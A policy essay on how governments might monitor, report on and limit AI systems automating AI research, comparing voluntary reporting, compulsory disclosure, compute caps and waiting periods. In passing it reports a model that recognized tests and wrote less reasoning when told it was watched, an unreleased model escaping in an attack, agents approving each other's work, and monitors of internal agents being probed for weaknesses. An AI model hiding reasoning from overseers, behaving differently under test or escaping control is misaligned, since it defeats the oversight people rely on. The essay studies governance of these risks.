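Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* reports that Johnson has called Congress "obviously less qualified" than the developers to understand the technology. One objection is that Congress's lack of knowledge is a reason to ask questions. An official who can't yet write a good safety standard can still read a company's figures and ask how it got them, and may then write a better standard.

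Even a reporting requirement can specify the wrong measure. If a 2024 law had required companies to report the share of their code written by AI, Anthropic's figure would now be near its ceiling and would reveal little about further changes. Starting with the measures that companies already use lets officials find out which ones are informative, provided they have the technical skill to judge. *Import AI 456* (Clark, 2026) describes a proposal for private oversight that would still depend on some technical competence within government.

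Ball told 80,000 Hours that his big concern is that society will lock itself into a bad arrangement and so bring about the outcome it wanted to avoid. This concern is serious for licensing or fixed safety standards, because companies and agencies organize themselves around such rules and then defend them. It is weaker for reporting, since President Trump could end the 2023 federal scheme just by revoking an order. A statute would be harder to repeal, but Congress could give it an expiry date.

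A government that holds off on a reporting law may still intervene in AI development, but with less information. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. According to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026), both restrictions ended within weeks after informal negotiations.

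In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues share much of Ball's caution. They aren't certain that deliberately slowing AI would be worth the harm, and they worry that officials could misuse a new regulatory apparatus. But they also fear that if nobody prepares, a public backlash could produce cruder measures, such as broad bans on data centres. They therefore recommend measures, including greater visibility for government, that would be cheap or useful even if automated research proves harmless.

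### Cost, secrecy and foreign competition

Ball puts audit fees at under 0.10% of revenue for the average public company, a figure he got by having an AI model analyse regulatory filings. At SB 53's revenue threshold of $500 million, that would be under $500,000 a year. AI audits may well cost more than financial ones, but a large frontier developer could afford several times as much. The effect on newcomers is a better reason for concern, and The Decoder argues that mandatory federal reviews would favour large, well-funded companies. A revenue threshold can exempt small developers, but that would include any with a dangerous model.

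The work of measurement is probably a bigger burden than the money. To estimate how much work agents did without human review, someone has to decide what counts as review and then go through the records. The Monitoring Act keeps this burden low by accepting metrics companies already have, but NIST would then receive figures it can't easily compare.

The need for secrecy is mainly an argument against publication. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that independent experts examine legitimately confidential details under secure conditions. Even a confidential report could leak, though, and a detailed account of how a leading company automates its research would be valuable to a rival. The Monitoring Act contains no confidentiality rule, so protection would depend on the testing agreement and existing law. Voluntary schemes can also be too secret. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*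 (Nolan, 2026) reports that the White House met the largest AI companies in August 2026 about rules for frontier models and kept the resulting rulebook private, which annoyed smaller labs.

The argument from foreign competition is that legal duties on American companies help Chinese companies, which don't have to follow them. Koonin (2026), of the Hoover Institution, adds that verification is harder for AI than it was for earlier technologies with military uses, so a country that restrains itself can't be sure that others are doing the same. Both points are much stronger arguments against limits on research than against mandatory reports, because a company can file a report without slowing a training run. Supporters of voluntary measurement can answer that mandatory reports make later limits easier to impose. They may, but Congress would still have to pass those limits, and could weigh competition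 with China then. Fist and colleagues want the United States to extend its lead over China to gain time for managing risks. Officials who don't know how fast research is speeding up will find it hard to judge how much time they have.

### Companies choose the measures and can stop

Suppose three developers join a voluntary scheme. One reports the share of its code that agents wrote, another reports the staff hours that agents saved, and the third drops out after a year. NIST can't compare the first two reports, or tell whether the third developer left because the paperwork was tedious or because its figures had become alarming. The companies that have handed the most review over to agents have the strongest reason to leave. Hatheway (2026) objects in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that a safety regime dependent on which CEO is in charge "is not a safety regime".

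Supporters have some answers. The Monitoring Act would let NIST ask how a company produced its estimate, which would make a flattering estimate easier to spot. NIST would also know which companies had refused to sign. A developer that left Ball's insurance scheme would lose its cover. Voluntary practice can also become law. OpenAI had published its safety policy voluntarily for more than two years before SB 53 required the company to follow it, and the policy didn't have to change.

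That example is the best evidence for starting with voluntary measures, but only a statute made the policy binding. Neither the Monitoring Act nor the Accord includes a date or a test for moving to compulsory reporting, so a company that wants to avoid compulsory reporting has little reason to measure well. Congress could change that incentive by setting a condition in advance, such as making reporting compulsory if the largest developers have not supplied comparable figures within eighteen months.

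## The case for compulsory disclosure without limits on research

Supporters of compulsory disclosure think officials need the same information from every leading developer before they can judge whether any limit on automated research makes sense. They don't want to wait for companies to agree on comparable figures, and they say a law can require this information without restricting the research. Most don't rule out limits later, and some want governments to start preparing them now.

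### What outsiders can't estimate

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) considers whether automated research could compress years of AI progress into months. Its 22 authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, as well as academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

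Their answer depends heavily on the returns to research effort, or r. Better AI systems act as additional researchers and build still better systems, but each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last. Once AI systems do all the research, progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1.

In their model, the growth rate of software quality, A, is proportional to A^(λ−β), where λ measures how much extra research labour adds to progress and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Averaging historical estimates gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling of quality takes about 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress reaches ten times today's pace after about 17 months. But if r, the ratio of λ to β, were 0.8 with the same β, each doubling would take about 15% longer than the last, and progress would gradually slow.

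The public data can't rule out either case. Chan and colleagues use central estimates of r from 1.2 to 1.9 for three subfields of AI, but the 90% range extends below 1 in two of them. The estimates also rest on a crude measure of research labour, the number of people who published papers in each subfield. The companies have better data, because they know how they divide their research spending among staff, experiments and running AI agents.

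Chan and colleagues therefore want policymakers to consider requiring standard reports to governments and third-party auditors. The reports would help to answer three questions:

- How likely is a sharp acceleration? Companies would report how far computing power, data, hard-to-automate tasks and slow steps such as training runs hold research back, along with the division of spending.
- Has it begun? They would report the share of research contributions that AI systems make and how fast their algorithms are becoming more efficient.
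- Do people still have control? They would report how they decide to widen internal deployment, how they use and oversee agents in high-stakes research decisions, and any incidents with internal systems.

Chan and colleagues would place stronger duties on companies whose systems are among the most capable at AI research, or exceed some threshold of that ability, which they leave for policymakers to set. They also suggest that outsiders could evaluate systems before internal deployment, or work inside the companies as resident inspectors do at American nuclear plants.

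But they also want governments to develop ways of slowing automated research, such as limits on how much capabilities can increase in a given period. They warn that a government could misuse such powers to hold back every company except one it favours. The paper is good evidence that people inside and outside the industry support reporting, but not that they would be content with reporting alone.

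### Why Apollo looks past code

Pistillo and colleagues keep more closely to disclosure. They argue that the usual measures of AI's output are losing their value. They note that the share of code written by agents is near its ceiling, and that OpenAI's research organization uses 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each human workday. When OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow equations, it ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours. One person would need roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to read the text the agents generated. The ratio of AI to human work will now be lopsided at any leading company, whether or not people are still in charge.

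Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues expect companies to keep handing review and decision-making to AI through 2027 and 2028, so a reporting standard written now could let regulators track the change as it happens.

The proposed standard has two layers. For review, companies would report how often planted faults get past both the monitors and the human reviewers, and how long people take to deal with an alert. For decision-making, they would report how independently agents work, what resources agents can use without approval, which decisions the company reserves for people, and whether those people exercise real judgement.

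CAISSI, the federal testing centre formerly called CAISI, would set up a task force to write the first version quickly and would then update it. Companies would report to government in confidence, put the information in the documents that state laws already require, or do both. The choice matters because companies can redact what they publish under state law. Independent or government assessors would check the information.

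Pistillo and colleagues doubt that voluntary arrangements will be enough. They point to the most extensive independent assessment so far, in which the evaluation organization METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Redactions covered most of the decisive evidence, and a planned check on the computing power devoted to safety was dropped midway.

Writing a standard "at speed" may be difficult. The Institute for Security and Technology cites a 2022 US law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years later, the government had still not settled what counts as a reportable incident. The task force could avoid some of that trouble by starting with facts that need little definition, such as which decisions a company reserves for people. A company can list those well before anyone agrees on how to measure recursive self-improvement.

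### A report on models in internal use

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) provides a more detailed list of questions. It counts a model as internally deployed if the model does AI research, generates training data, evaluates models or maintains core infrastructure, even if customers can also use it. Under Kwon and Casper's narrower definition, the reports would no longer cover a model once it went on sale, even if it was still writing its successor's training code.

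Their questions fall under four headings:

- Capabilities: how the model compares with the company's public ones, how it scores on tests of AI research, and what share of the computing power for running models goes to internal ones.
- Usage: which tasks the model does, how long it works without human steering, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.
- Safety mitigations: which safeguards the company uses, and how hard it has tried to defeat them.
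- Governance: which uses the company forbids, who has access, and what staff do when a model behaves worryingly.

Charnock and colleagues would prioritise four items because they are useful and easy to supply: the behaviours a company monitors and its planned responses, the gap between internal and public models, the safeguards, and the share of training changes that experts review. For model A in the earlier example, a regulator would have learned from these answers in the spring that an unreleased model was writing most of its successor's training code and that people were checking, say, a tenth of the changes.

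Reports would be due every 90 days or after a significant change in internal use, whichever came sooner. Charnock and colleagues define a significant change by drawing on a proposal by Delaney and colleagues (2026) that ties reports to a developer's safety case, the structured argument that its system is safe enough. The developer would report whenever something invalidated that argument, with longer reports for larger increases in risk. When little had changed, a short confirmation would be enough. Charnock and colleagues would also require a report on each new use of a model for sensitive work, such as having agents take over code review, even if the company thought its existing safety case covered it. The company could not wait until its next quarterly report to disclose such a use.

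The public would get a summary, while regulators and trusted outside experts would see the details. This is meant to protect trade secrets and avoid fuelling a race. If a company announced that it had moved much of its computing power to internal research, its rivals might do the same. OpenAI has the opposite worry, that competition could intensify if developers and governments lack shared measurements of progress. Neither argument comes with direct evidence. Confidential reports would help with the first problem more than the second, since rivals would still be guessing about each other.

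### OpenAI's blueprint and the FRONTIER Act

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal law published in June, is more explicit about research automation than the main House bill that followed it. Companies would publish safety frameworks and reports explaining, among other things, how they track progress towards recursive self-improvement. They would share measurements of that progress with CAISI, and CAISI-certified assessors would periodically evaluate the measurements using CAISI's methods. The blueprint also calls for annual audits and for testing of the most capable models before public release.

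CAISI could recommend changes to a model but could not block it, and a developer could release the model if CAISI missed its deadline. The proposed incident reports cover "deployed models", so they might leave out an escape by a model still in testing, such as the unreleased model in the Hugging Face attack.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. Its reporting provisions closely follow California's and do not include any measure of research automation. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would write minimum requirements for the frameworks and might be able to add some measures that way.

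The bill would fix two weaknesses in California's law. A developer that redacted a published framework or transparency report would have to send the Under Secretary the full text. Loss of control of a frontier model would also count as a critical safety incident even if nobody died or was hurt, so the Hugging Face attack would probably have been reportable within 72 hours.

However, the July bill went beyond disclosure. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model after finding in writing that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The suspension would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. No reported figure would automatically trigger a suspension, but a company's reports could supply the evidence for one.

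The two proposals also treat state law differently, and the House sponsors have changed their approach more than once. Their June draft, described in Hendrix's *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), would have overridden for three years state laws specifically regulating the development of AI models. The July bill instead barred states from imposing new obligations on transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte presented this as a way to prevent a patchwork of state rules. Trahan's summary names the California, New York and Illinois statutes as the clause's targets, although the word "new" might suggest that existing laws would survive. State attorneys general could still have chosen to receive the federal reports and sue over violations.

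Hashim, Irwin and Ford report that the revised bill would not override stronger state laws. It sets no binding federal safety standards, but it would still let the government block dangerous models. California could then keep the parts of SB 53 that are stricter than the federal bill, and could probably later require the figures on computing power that its November report recommends.

OpenAI eventually wants a single national framework. It calls its approach "reverse federalism", in which states develop similar laws first and Congress then adopts the common parts. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, counts the laws in California, New York and Illinois as steps towards such a standard. Under the blueprint, Congress would override state laws on the same frontier risks once a comprehensive federal framework is in place, but the Institute for Security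 and Technology sees a risk in the timing. Congress can override state laws with a single sentence of legislation, whereas CAISI may need years to develop measurements and certify assessors. If Congress acted too early, companies would for a time have fewer duties than they have now. The revised FRONTIER Act avoids this problem but doesn't give companies the uniform rules they want.

### Whether anyone could act on a report

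Disclosure changes behaviour only if someone who reads the report can act on it. The Institute for Security and Technology makes this objection to OpenAI's blueprint, arguing that detecting a failure obliges nobody to respond unless the law also defines a consequence. The institute considers publicity and later liability workable for most risks, but neither can reverse a catastrophe.

One argument for disclosure without limits is that the people who read the reports can act on them even if they cannot restrict research. A government that knew one company's agents were approving each other's work could send testers to that company, warn other developers or prepare an emergency plan. Technical experts can also find faults that a company has missed. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking parts of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents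 and found several new weaknesses. He could not order Anthropic to fix them, but a company that learns of such weaknesses has its own reasons to fix them.

This works less well when a company understands the danger and continues because its rivals are continuing too. Government would then have to act, and might be too slow. Suppose the 17-month estimate were right and Congress passed a law like the July FRONTIER Act on the day that AI systems took over all research at a leading company. The bill gives large developers a year to publish their first frameworks. By then, on the same model, progress would be running at about three times today's pace. If r were below 1, there would be far more time. So the case for disclosure without limits is strongest if acceleration is slow, and reports would be one of the few ways to find out whether it is. Given this uncertainty, Chan and colleagues ask governments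 to prepare their responses in advance and activate them as evidence arrives.

A report may also give officials false reassurance. A developer could truthfully state that experts review 90% of changes to its training code, even if the experts only glance at most of them before approving them. A developer could also deliberately understate a risk, and Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders without access to its internal systems would struggle to tell. They reply that developers have little incentive to mislead, because a written record could later expose them. But a record deters only companies that expect someone to check it, and it doesn't prevent honest mistakes. They also note that pressure to publish could discourage companies from examining their own practices too closely.

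Better questions would remove some of the false comfort. Pistillo and colleagues ask how many planted faults reviewers miss, a question that is harder to satisfy with hasty approvals than how many changes they read. Without compulsory reports, officials rely on what companies choose to publish, which can mislead them in the same way and is harder to compare. A law could also make companies disclose the limits of their figures. The July FRONTIER Act would require independent verifiers to describe any material restriction on what they could examine. If developers had to do the same, a regulator could see whether a company reporting few incidents had monitored every internal agent or only those on its main platform.

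## The case for reports that can trigger limits on automation

Disclosure alone does little to stop a company that understands a danger but carries on because its rivals do. A third group therefore wants government to be able to slow or stop a developer's work if its reports show that AI systems are taking over its research too fast or with too little supervision.

### Knowing about a danger without the power to act

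Something similar happened with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, recounts that OpenAI found the model extremely good at hacking and paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more tests. The testers found that Astra could recognize a test about half the time, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading. They told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A regulator with the same findings but no power to act on them could not have stopped the release. Rodriguez adds that under a 2025 change to its safety framework, OpenAI may relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them.

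The other argument is that AI may advance too quickly for an agency to wait for new powers after it receives a report. Wiblin thinks progress might run at two to twenty times today's pace once AI systems do essentially all the work of developing their successors. At ten times today's pace, one quarterly report would cover as much progress as companies now make in two and a half years, and its information would be badly outdated by the time a legislature granted those powers.

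Those speeds are guesses, and progress could slow down. Supporters of triggers can accept this uncertainty, because a limit that takes effect only at a set threshold imposes little burden if no company reaches it. The Institute for Progress, the think tank where Fist and Khan work, proposes such a system, in which government would specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed one, government would give it incentives to shift staff and computing power towards spreading existing AI more widely or making further automation safer.

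Few of the other proposals are so automatic. Some would let officials impose limits, using reports as evidence. Others would impose a limit from the start and use reports to check that companies comply.

### California's proposed cap

California's November report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommends giving officials the power to cap "the development and use of recursive self-improvement", according to the governor's announcement, carried in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Governor Newsom's position has changed considerably since 2024, when he vetoed a bill that would have required outside audits and a kill switch, according to CalMatters. The new recommendations include both measures.

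Wiblin describes the cap as a limit on how much computing power a company can use to have AI systems do AI research. If he is right, the cap fits well with the recommendation that developers disclose the computing power they use to automate AI development, because companies would report the same figure that the state would limit. Officials could collect that figure for a while to learn what is normal before setting the limit.

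The announcement does not specify a ceiling, and its summary of the recommendations does not explain what officials would have to find before imposing one or how long it could last. It also defines recursive self-improvement narrowly, as an AI model designing its own successor without human input. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes the recommendation more broadly, as allowing limits on the use of AI to design AI.

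If model A from the earlier example wrote and reviewed all of B's training code and an engineer approved the final run, the narrow definition might not apply, because a person was involved. A company could therefore avoid that definition by keeping a single human signature. The broad definition would apply, but it would also cover an engineer who asks a chatbot to fix a bug. A statute would need a definition between the two.

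California's report separately recommends an emergency shutdown power for when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. That power deals with a dangerous model that is already running, while a cap would work earlier by slowing the company's work on its next model.

None of this is law, but its prospects are fairly good. Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats in both houses of California's legislature, and *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work on the recommendations from January. Wiblin considers a court challenge a bigger threat to the state's rules than an override by Congress.

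### Bills in Congress

The closest federal counterpart is the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. Hashim and colleagues call it the first bill to deal directly with the pace of development. Under the bill, CAISI could require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, or what goes into developing them, and to maintain "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Government evaluators inside the companies would test models before both internal and external deployment, so they would have examined model A in January, before it started work on B.

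Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act puts the main check later. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model. By that description, the company would have needed permission for B in September, after A had already done its work. Hashim and colleagues also think the bill would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does with new models. The revised FRONTIER Act adds a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement, which could give officials grounds to use the act's power to block a model.

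Two other bills would prohibit the activity outright. Representative Ro Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act is meant to ban recursive AI, according to Common Dreams. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on artificial superintelligence (Irwin, 2026, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*). Their bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026).

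A ban has the advantage of not depending on an agency to read a report correctly and act in time. But reports under a ban would mainly serve to catch violations, so a company would have a strong reason to describe its research in terms that kept it outside the ban. Under the SAFE AI Act, officials could tighten or loosen the limits as companies reported their figures, and a company with good safeguards might benefit from disclosing them.

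Hashim and colleagues think timing is the draft's biggest problem. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most other measures would not take effect for 18 months. If Congress passed the act in January 2027, the bounds on capability growth might not apply until mid-2028, about a year after Wiblin thinks full recursive self-improvement could become possible.

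The president can also veto any of these bills. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin counts 56 Democratic senators and at least 250 Democratic representatives in the new Congress. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. He thinks an override will be hard to get at today's level of concern, unless sponsors weaken a bill until it is not especially useful.

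### What the companies have asked for and done

The July statement *Pacing the Frontier* called on government to help develop tools for pacing AI development, but did not call for a slowdown now. Its signatories wrote that every company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted the statement in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly supported the statement, according to Fist and Khan in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*.

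Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. He had changed his mind because of AI's growing part in building its own successors and the attack on Hugging Face, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He believed that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used it well. He wanted AI companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, but noted that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support.

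By the end of November, Amodei was proposing legislation. One of the five principles in his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) is a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in the form of a waiting period for people to study a new model before it helps build the next one. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he wants Congress to set the wait at 60 to 90 days and let a qualified agency extend it. The agency would need information from the company to justify an extension, so reports could lengthen the wait even though they would not start it. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period for new models that advance the frontier, with an exemption for safety work.

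How much a wait slows a company depends on how quickly it produces models. Suppose a company needs 60 days to build each model with the help of the last one. It could build about six generations in a year with no wait between them, about five with a 14-day wait, and two or three with a 90-day wait. The real effect would be smaller, because older models could keep working during the wait. A 14-day wait would barely slow a company that took a year to build each model.

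Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the company wanted to improve security and alignment first, and that no incident prompted the delay. Dozens of engineers have moved from expanding capabilities to safety, security and related work, and Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Smaller-scale research continues. The company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its security in January.

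The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a median estimate in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by 2 to 3 days. Each week that Anthropic waits therefore delays them by half a day at most. The effect is probably this small partly because Anthropic is still doing some research, but more because of its competitors. Freedom Bunker notes that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and cites Amodei's remark that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

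The estimate comes from a forecasting model and measures only time, so the delay may still be worthwhile if it makes the next Claude harder to steal or better aligned. The estimate also doesn't cover a longer, complete halt at one company. But postponing one training run seems to give everyone almost no extra time. That supports Amodei's view that voluntary measures are not enough and that only law can secure widespread compliance.

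In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should set its own pace at all, and points out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is winning the race. A rule that preserved the current order would suit Anthropic. Legislation would at least take the final decision away from the companies, though they would still lobby over its terms.

### Compute caps and compulsory waits

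The most detailed designs for limits also come from the AI Futures Project. Its *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) suggests requiring companies to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that they publish, leaving at most 5% for improving capabilities. The companies would keep earning revenue, and the government would adjust the percentages after measuring how fast capabilities were growing.

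A November version, Larsen and Dean's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), would cap capabilities research directly. Companies would first publish a breakdown of how they use their computing power, which an independent auditor would check. In the paper's example, a company spends 64% on capabilities research, 19% on serving customers and 4% on other research. A 15% cap would cut the capabilities share by about three-quarters. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They don't think a year is enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to put a more durable policy in place.

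So that auditors could check the breakdown, a company would log every job on its chips, including the hours used, the person or account running it, and the model and data involved. Dean and Larsen concede that a company with a strong motive to cheat could defeat the basic method. They think auditors could keep the error to about 6% with extra measures. If that means six percentage points of a company's total computing power, a company that reported 15% might really be using 21%.

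The August proposals also include a compulsory lag. Companies could use a model for AI research only some months, perhaps nine, after it finished training. If model A finished training in January, it could not work on its successor, model B, until October. The company would have good reason to sell A in the meantime, so customers and outside researchers would see it before it began work on B. A lag would also delay when a model capable of sabotaging AI research could do so.

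Another advantage of the lag is that it slows companies most when progress is fastest, so people who doubt that automated research will cause a sharp acceleration have less reason to object. A fixed cap on computing power delays progress mostly early on, while models are still relatively weak. The AI Futures Project would rather have the delay later, when the risks are greater and more capable models can help with safety research. The project is confident that strict limits should begin around when AI fully automates software engineering, which its members' median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030.

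A lag is hard to check because auditors have to review what each model has been doing and decide whether it counts as AI research. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that almost any such limit, even one not defined in terms of computing power, requires verified reports on how companies use their chips, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. If he is right, legislators could require those reports now, before deciding which limit they want.

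### Definitions and exemptions

Any cap on capabilities research requires regulators to distinguish it from safety research, which the AI Futures Project expects to be very hard. Most research is probably a mixture of the two, and the company doing it knows far more about it than the regulator does. The project proposes making companies publish the code and results of anything they classify as safety research. A company that mislabeled capabilities research as safety research would then be paying for work its competitors could use for free.

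A company that has to publish its experiments may keep its production code out of them, which would make them less relevant to its actual models. The project would start with a small compulsory share for safety, such as 5%, and raise it after working out what companies can keep private.

Companies can also satisfy a rule's wording without changing much. Mowshowitz notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its own safety policy. A company that reports one way for the law and manages itself another way could keep its official figures below a trigger level indefinitely. This danger is smaller for figures an auditor can check against the logs than for written risk assessments.

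Limits could also hold back the safety work that AI systems now do. If only older models may do research, safety researchers can't use the newest ones either, perhaps when they most need them. Anthropic's 14-day rule avoids this by exempting safety work. The AI Futures Project would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to game.

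An exemption brings back part of the original risk, though, because it would let a new and little-studied model work on the tests that might expose its own faults. A narrower exemption might let new models look for faults while older models or people judge the results.

### Research abroad and the misuse of limits

One objection to a state limit is that it might drive research elsewhere. Wiblin replies that companies can't move all their researchers out of California within months, and that the state can, with some limits, regulate any company that does business there. His reply works best for a temporary measure, because a company could move a good deal of its research over several years.

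At the national level, this objection concerns China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work so closely. They learn from American models and methods, so slower progress in the United States would slow them too. The article concludes that limits on computing power or automated research would use up a sizable part of the American lead, but probably not all of it.

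The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development halted. A 15% cap is milder than a halt, but its estimated benefit is also about a year, so the United States probably couldn't keep the cap for long unless China slowed down too. The project's fallback is to speed up again if China comes close. Officials would then need good information about Chinese progress, which they can't get from American developers' reports.

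Amodei accepts that America's lead over China limits how far democracies can slow down. But Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Without a figure, opponents of limits can cite China however far behind it is. A law could specify how small the lead must become before a cap on automation lapses, so both sides would at least have to argue about a number.

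Officials could also misuse a power to stop research. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, who complains that Amodei's plan has no safeguard against bad regulators and would let the big companies write the rules. Fist and colleagues, who also worry about misuse, don't want any new rules to disadvantage more cautious developers.

The AI Futures Project prefers, in principle, a system in which independent assessors estimate the risk at each company and government sets a maximum. But it acknowledges that a hostile government could skew such judgements against a company it disliked, whereas a compute cap applies equally to every frontier developer and makes cheating easier to prove. The SAFE AI Act would leave much to officials' judgement, and California's proposed power might too. A number fixed in the statute would be harder to abuse, but also harder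 to correct if it proved wrong.

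## Which developers should have to report

Any reporting law, whether or not it also imposes limits, needs a threshold for which developers it covers. Existing laws base theirs on training compute, and the American state laws also use revenue. A threshold could instead be based on what a company's models can do, or on how much of its research is done by AI systems.

SB 53 includes three criteria that are useful for comparing these options, though no single measure does well on all of them. By 1 January 2027, and annually after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions. Under the text reproduced by AGORA, it must consider how early a company can tell whether the law covers it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

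### Estimating training compute

For most language models, training compute is about six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of training tokens (the word fragments it learns from). For each token, the chips do about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore takes about

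6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

That is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 but only about a third of California's 10^26. The developer would have to train a model of this size on about 42 trillion tokens to reach California's threshold. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those parameters go into the formula.

A company chooses both numbers before training starts, so it can usually tell in advance whether the law will apply. SB 53 can therefore cover a developer from the start of a training run.

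Outsiders rarely know either number, so they have to estimate from the hardware. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 can perform at most roughly 3 × 10^14 operations per second. If the chips averaged a third of that for 95 days, training took about 2 × 10^25 operations. A regulator with a company's chip records could check the company's own figure the same way.

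Without those records, estimates can be far off. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov recalls guessing that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations. He now thinks several of them took less than a third of that.

### Which operations count

Besides fine-tuning, SB 53 counts reinforcement learning and any other material modification to a model. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for doing them well, has to count because much of what models can do now comes from it. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives figures from a comparison of several OpenAI models by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same pretraining loss (0.904 and 0.902), a measure of how badly a model predicts text, but they scored 127 and 149 on a general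 capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either, 0.876, but scored only 137.

Counting later training makes the total less predictable. A model pretrained with 9 × 10^25 operations would cross California's threshold partway through a further 2 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, perhaps after the company had already started using an early version internally.

California's SB 53 doesn't mention synthetic data, which one model generates to train another. Generating it can take a lot of computation. A model uses about two operations per parameter for each token, so a 400-billion-parameter model would use about 1.2 × 10^25 operations to generate 15 trillion tokens. If the developer kept only a tenth of the output, producing the same 15 trillion would take 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which alone exceeds SB 53's threshold. The recitals to the EU's AI Act, by contrast, list synthetic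 data generation among the operations that count.

Failed experiments probably don't count toward California's threshold, since the definition refers to "the original training run". Excluding them is reasonable for measuring a model, because an abandoned run adds nothing to the model's parameters, but it works badly for measuring a company's research. A company could use 3 × 10^26 operations on experiments that AI agents designed, then train a model on the basis of the results with 5 × 10^25 operations, without being covered by the law.

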